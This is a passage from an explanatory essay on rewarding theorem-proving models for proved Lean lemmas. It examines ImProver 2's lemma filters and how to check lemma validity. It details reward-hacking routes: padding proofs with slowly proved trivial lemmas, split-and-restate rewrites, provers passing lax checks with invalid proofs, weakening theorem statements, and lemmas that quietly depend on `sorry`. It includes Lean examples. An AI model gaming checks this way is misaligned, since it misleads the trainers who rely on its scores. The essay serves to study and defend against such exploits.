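The last two lemmas, half of the sketch, follow almost immediately from the choice of k. Most of the difficulty is in the second, for which LEAP wrote a further plan with seven lemmas. The decomposition is still good, because it reduces a question about choosing k to a clean inequality, and the easy lemmas are needed to get the contradiction. But a trainer that gave credit for each proved lemma would reward the two easy ones first, although the idea behind the proof is in the choice of k and the inequality.

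LEAP also writes lemmas that its current sketch doesn't use and keeps them in a shared memory so that any later subgoal can use them. With the shared memory, LEAP solved 83.3% of the easier problems and 56.7% of the harder ones in its developers' olympiad benchmark, compared with 73.3% and 40.0% without it. Each set has 30 problems, so the gains are three problems and five. Kung and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the lemmas written in advance and partly to not having to prove the same thing twice. A filter that discarded every unused lemma immediately would lose whatever the advance lemmas contribute.

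### ImProver 2's tests for a lemma that counts

ImProver 2 is the closest published case of a model trained to produce more lemmas. It rewrites proofs that are already complete. One version is trained to make proofs more modular, which the developers measure by counting each proof's separate subproofs, most of them introduced with `have`.

Training starts from a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model writes several new versions of every proof. The trainer then pairs better versions with worse ones and trains the model to prefer the better ones. A version that compiles and adds lemmas beats one that fails or adds fewer lemmas. Only complete proofs can win, so the model can't gain by leaving a hard lemma unproved, but it can gain by padding a proof with extra lemmas.

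The developers expected this, and a lemma has to pass several tests before it counts. The appendix to *ImProver 2* defines them:

- **Duplicates.** Lean first puts each goal into a standard form, by unfolding definitions, carrying out computations and ignoring variable names and the order of hypotheses. A lemma doesn't count if its standard form matches any goal that has already appeared in the proof.
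- **Wrappers.** A lemma doesn't count if it only adds or removes "for all" or "if" at the front of the goal it came from.
- **Length.** The lemma's own proof must have more than two steps.
- **Use.** The main proof must use the lemma, or another lemma that counts must use it.

A lemma counts as used only if the main proof depends on it, directly or through other lemmas. The definition starts with the lemmas that appear in the main proof, then repeatedly adds the lemmas used to prove those already included, until there are none left to add (the result is called a least fixed point). If `side_fact` only helps to prove another lemma that the main proof doesn't depend on, neither lemma counts.

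Here is how the lemmas from the divisibility theorem would do under these definitions. Each one is now a `have` inside a complete proof, and the main proof uses it.

| Lemma | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the theorem | No, it is a duplicate |
| `pos_copy`, proved by citing `h` | No, its proof is too short |
| `side_fact`, proved by `rfl` | No, its proof is too short |
| `side_fact`, proved in three steps | Yes |
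| `reordered` | Yes, if its proof has at least three steps |
| `by_two`, proved in two steps | No, its proof is too short |
| `by_two`, proved in three steps | Yes |

The duplicate test doesn't catch `pos_copy`, because it compares lemmas with goals and `pos_copy` repeats a hypothesis. It also misses `reordered`, because swapping the terms of a sum requires a theorem about addition and can't be done by unfolding definitions.

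The length test counts the steps in the proof that the model wrote. It doesn't check whether a single tactic could have done the job. A model can therefore get an easy fact past it by proving the fact slowly:

```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have side : n + 0 = n := by
    cases n
    · rfl
    · rfl
  rw [← side, side]
  -- the real proof starts here
```

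The proof of `side` takes three steps because it splits into the cases n = 0 and n > 0, although `rfl` alone would have proved it. The next line changes every n in the goal to n + 0 and then back, so the main proof uses `side` but makes no progress by doing so.

A model could do this many times. The facts 1 + n = n + 1, 2 + n = n + 2 and so on are all different, so the duplicate test wouldn't remove them. If each proof cites the fact before it and the main proof cites only the last, they all pass the test for use. These are predictions from the definitions, and no one has reported a model doing it.

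A better length test would try a few automatic tactics on each lemma and discard any lemma that one of them proves. That would catch `side` however slowly the model proved it. It would also discard `by_two` if one of the tactics could prove it, so the trainer would have to decide whether an easy lemma can still be worth stating, as the two easiest were in LEAP's sketch about polynomial roots.

### What the model learned to write

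Training did increase the count. The developers tested each version of the model on human proofs from several research libraries and took the best of 16 attempts at each proof. The table shows the average number of counted lemmas that rewriting added per theorem.

| Version | Lemmas added per theorem |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.003 |
| Starting model, with extra information about the proof | 0.007 |
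| After round 1 | 0.062 |
| After round 2 | 0.134 |
| After round 3 | 0.143 |
| After round 4 | 0.096 |

The best version added about 0.14 lemmas per theorem. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting added 0.120 without special training, or 0.183 when it had the same extra information. One table in *ImProver 2* gives the share of theorems the best version improved as 11.8%, but another gives 6.5%, which is the figure for the fourth round. The average gain on an improved theorem was therefore either 1.2 or 2.2 lemmas.

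Those small numbers are some evidence against runaway padding, since a model that had learned to add pointless lemmas at will should have been able to add many to almost any proof. But four rounds is a short training run, and the model also had instructions not to create artificial structure for the sake of the metric. The developers didn't train a version without the filters or report how many lemmas the filters removed, so we can't tell whether the filters, the instructions or the short training kept the count down.

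Some of the printed rewrites look padded all the same. One concerns KD and KDB, two systems of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The theorem is that KDB can prove everything KD can. The human proof is one line long. It applies a library theorem, which reduces the problem to showing that every axiom of KD is also an axiom of KDB, and lets automation check that. The model's version takes about ten tactics and has two lemmas:

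- If every axiom of KD is an axiom of KDB, then KDB can prove everything KD can.
- Every axiom of KD is an axiom of KDB.

The score rose from 0 to 2. The second lemma contains the content of the theorem. The first only restates the library theorem for these two systems, and its proof just calls that theorem. That proof has three steps, the minimum for a lemma to count.

The developers say this rewrite exposes structure that others could reuse. That seems generous for the first lemma, since the library theorem covers every pair of systems and would be more useful. The paper also prints a proof with the same two-part structure for a different pair of logics, so the model may have found a template that fits many theorems in that library. The average gain in that library was 0.219 lemmas per theorem, compared with 0.143 overall. But the developers don't break this down by type of lemma, and two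 proofs are too few to establish a pattern.

The first lemma has the form "if A, then the goal". It should fail the wrapper test as the appendix defines it, because removing "if A" leaves the original goal. The published score of 2 counts the lemma anyway, so the program that computes the score is probably more lenient than the written definition.

Another rewrite leaves almost all the difficulty in one lemma. The theorem states that a certain polynomial, computed from a polynomial p, is zero. The human proof treats p = 0 and p ≠ 0 as separate cases. The model turned each case into a lemma and combined the two, which again raised the score from 0 to 2. The lemma for p = 0 needs only a couple of rewrites, while the other contains nearly all of the original proof. This is the same kind of split as dividing the divisibility theorem into n = 1 and n > 1, but it occurs in a real library. The split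 may make the proof easier to read, but a prover that had proved only the p = 0 lemma would have made almost no progress.

The developers acknowledge that their safeguards "do not eliminate all stylistically debatable decompositions". They also call the metric a stand-in for quality, and they didn't ask these libraries' maintainers whether they preferred the new proofs.

These examples, which come from rewriting finished proofs, are the best available evidence that a reward for lemmas encourages padding. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of a prover that learned during training to exploit rewards for proved lemmas. One proof by the model that Kim and Yun trained with tactic scores opens by restating one of the theorem's hypotheses, as `pos_copy` does, but as with that model's other redundant steps, there is no evidence that the scores caused this. The clearest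 case of a model learning to exploit a reward for writing statements is the conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' experiments, which wrote statements with long chains of "or", but these were practice problems, not lemmas for a proof.

The lack of reports of provers farming partial credit isn't very reassuring, because hardly anyone has run an experiment that would reveal it. Most recent provers get no reward for a lemma in an unfinished proof. ProD-RL's prover is rewarded for such lemmas, but Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often it padded its proofs.

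### Checking each lemma as strictly as a theorem

A trainer who rewards proved lemmas also has to make sure the proofs are valid, because provers have earned rewards for invalid ones. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that partway through one training run, 999 of 1,024 proofs passed the original checks but only 286 passed a stricter one.

With an outcome reward, one strict check of the finished proof is enough, because an invalid lemma that the theorem depends on makes the whole proof invalid. An unfinished proof doesn't get that check, so its lemmas are only checked individually. A loophole in the lemma check would do the most damage in groups where every attempt fails to prove the theorem, because GRPO can then reinforce an invalid lemma as strongly as it would a complete proof.

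The check has to cover the lemma's statement as well as its proof. *GAR* (2025) describes a prover that could revise its own work during training and used this ability to make the theorems easier. By the fourth training step, it had altered 74% of the statements at least once. With a penalty for altering them, the rate stayed below 40%.

A trainer can detect this for a theorem by comparing the prover's version with the original. A lemma the prover wrote has no original, but the trainer can create one by saving the statement when Lean accepts the sketch. A tool like Lean's comparator can check later proofs against the saved statements. The prover can still propose an easy lemma, but it can't propose a hard one and then get credit for proving something simpler.

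The trainer also has to check what each lemma's proof depends on. Here the prover has left `reordered` as a gap and used it to prove one of the lemmas from the honest sketch:

```lean
lemma reordered (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 6 ∣ 5 * n + n ^ 3 := by sorry

lemma by_two' (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n := by
  have h6 := reordered n h
  omega
```

The proof of `by_two'` is valid if `reordered` is true, and it contains no `sorry`. But the prover has only shown that a number divisible by 6 is divisible by 2. It could get divisibility by 3 in the same way and appear to have proved both halves of the theorem, when all the work remains to be done. Running `#print axioms` on `by_two'` would show that it depends on `sorryAx`, so the trainer has to run that check on every lemma before giving it credit.
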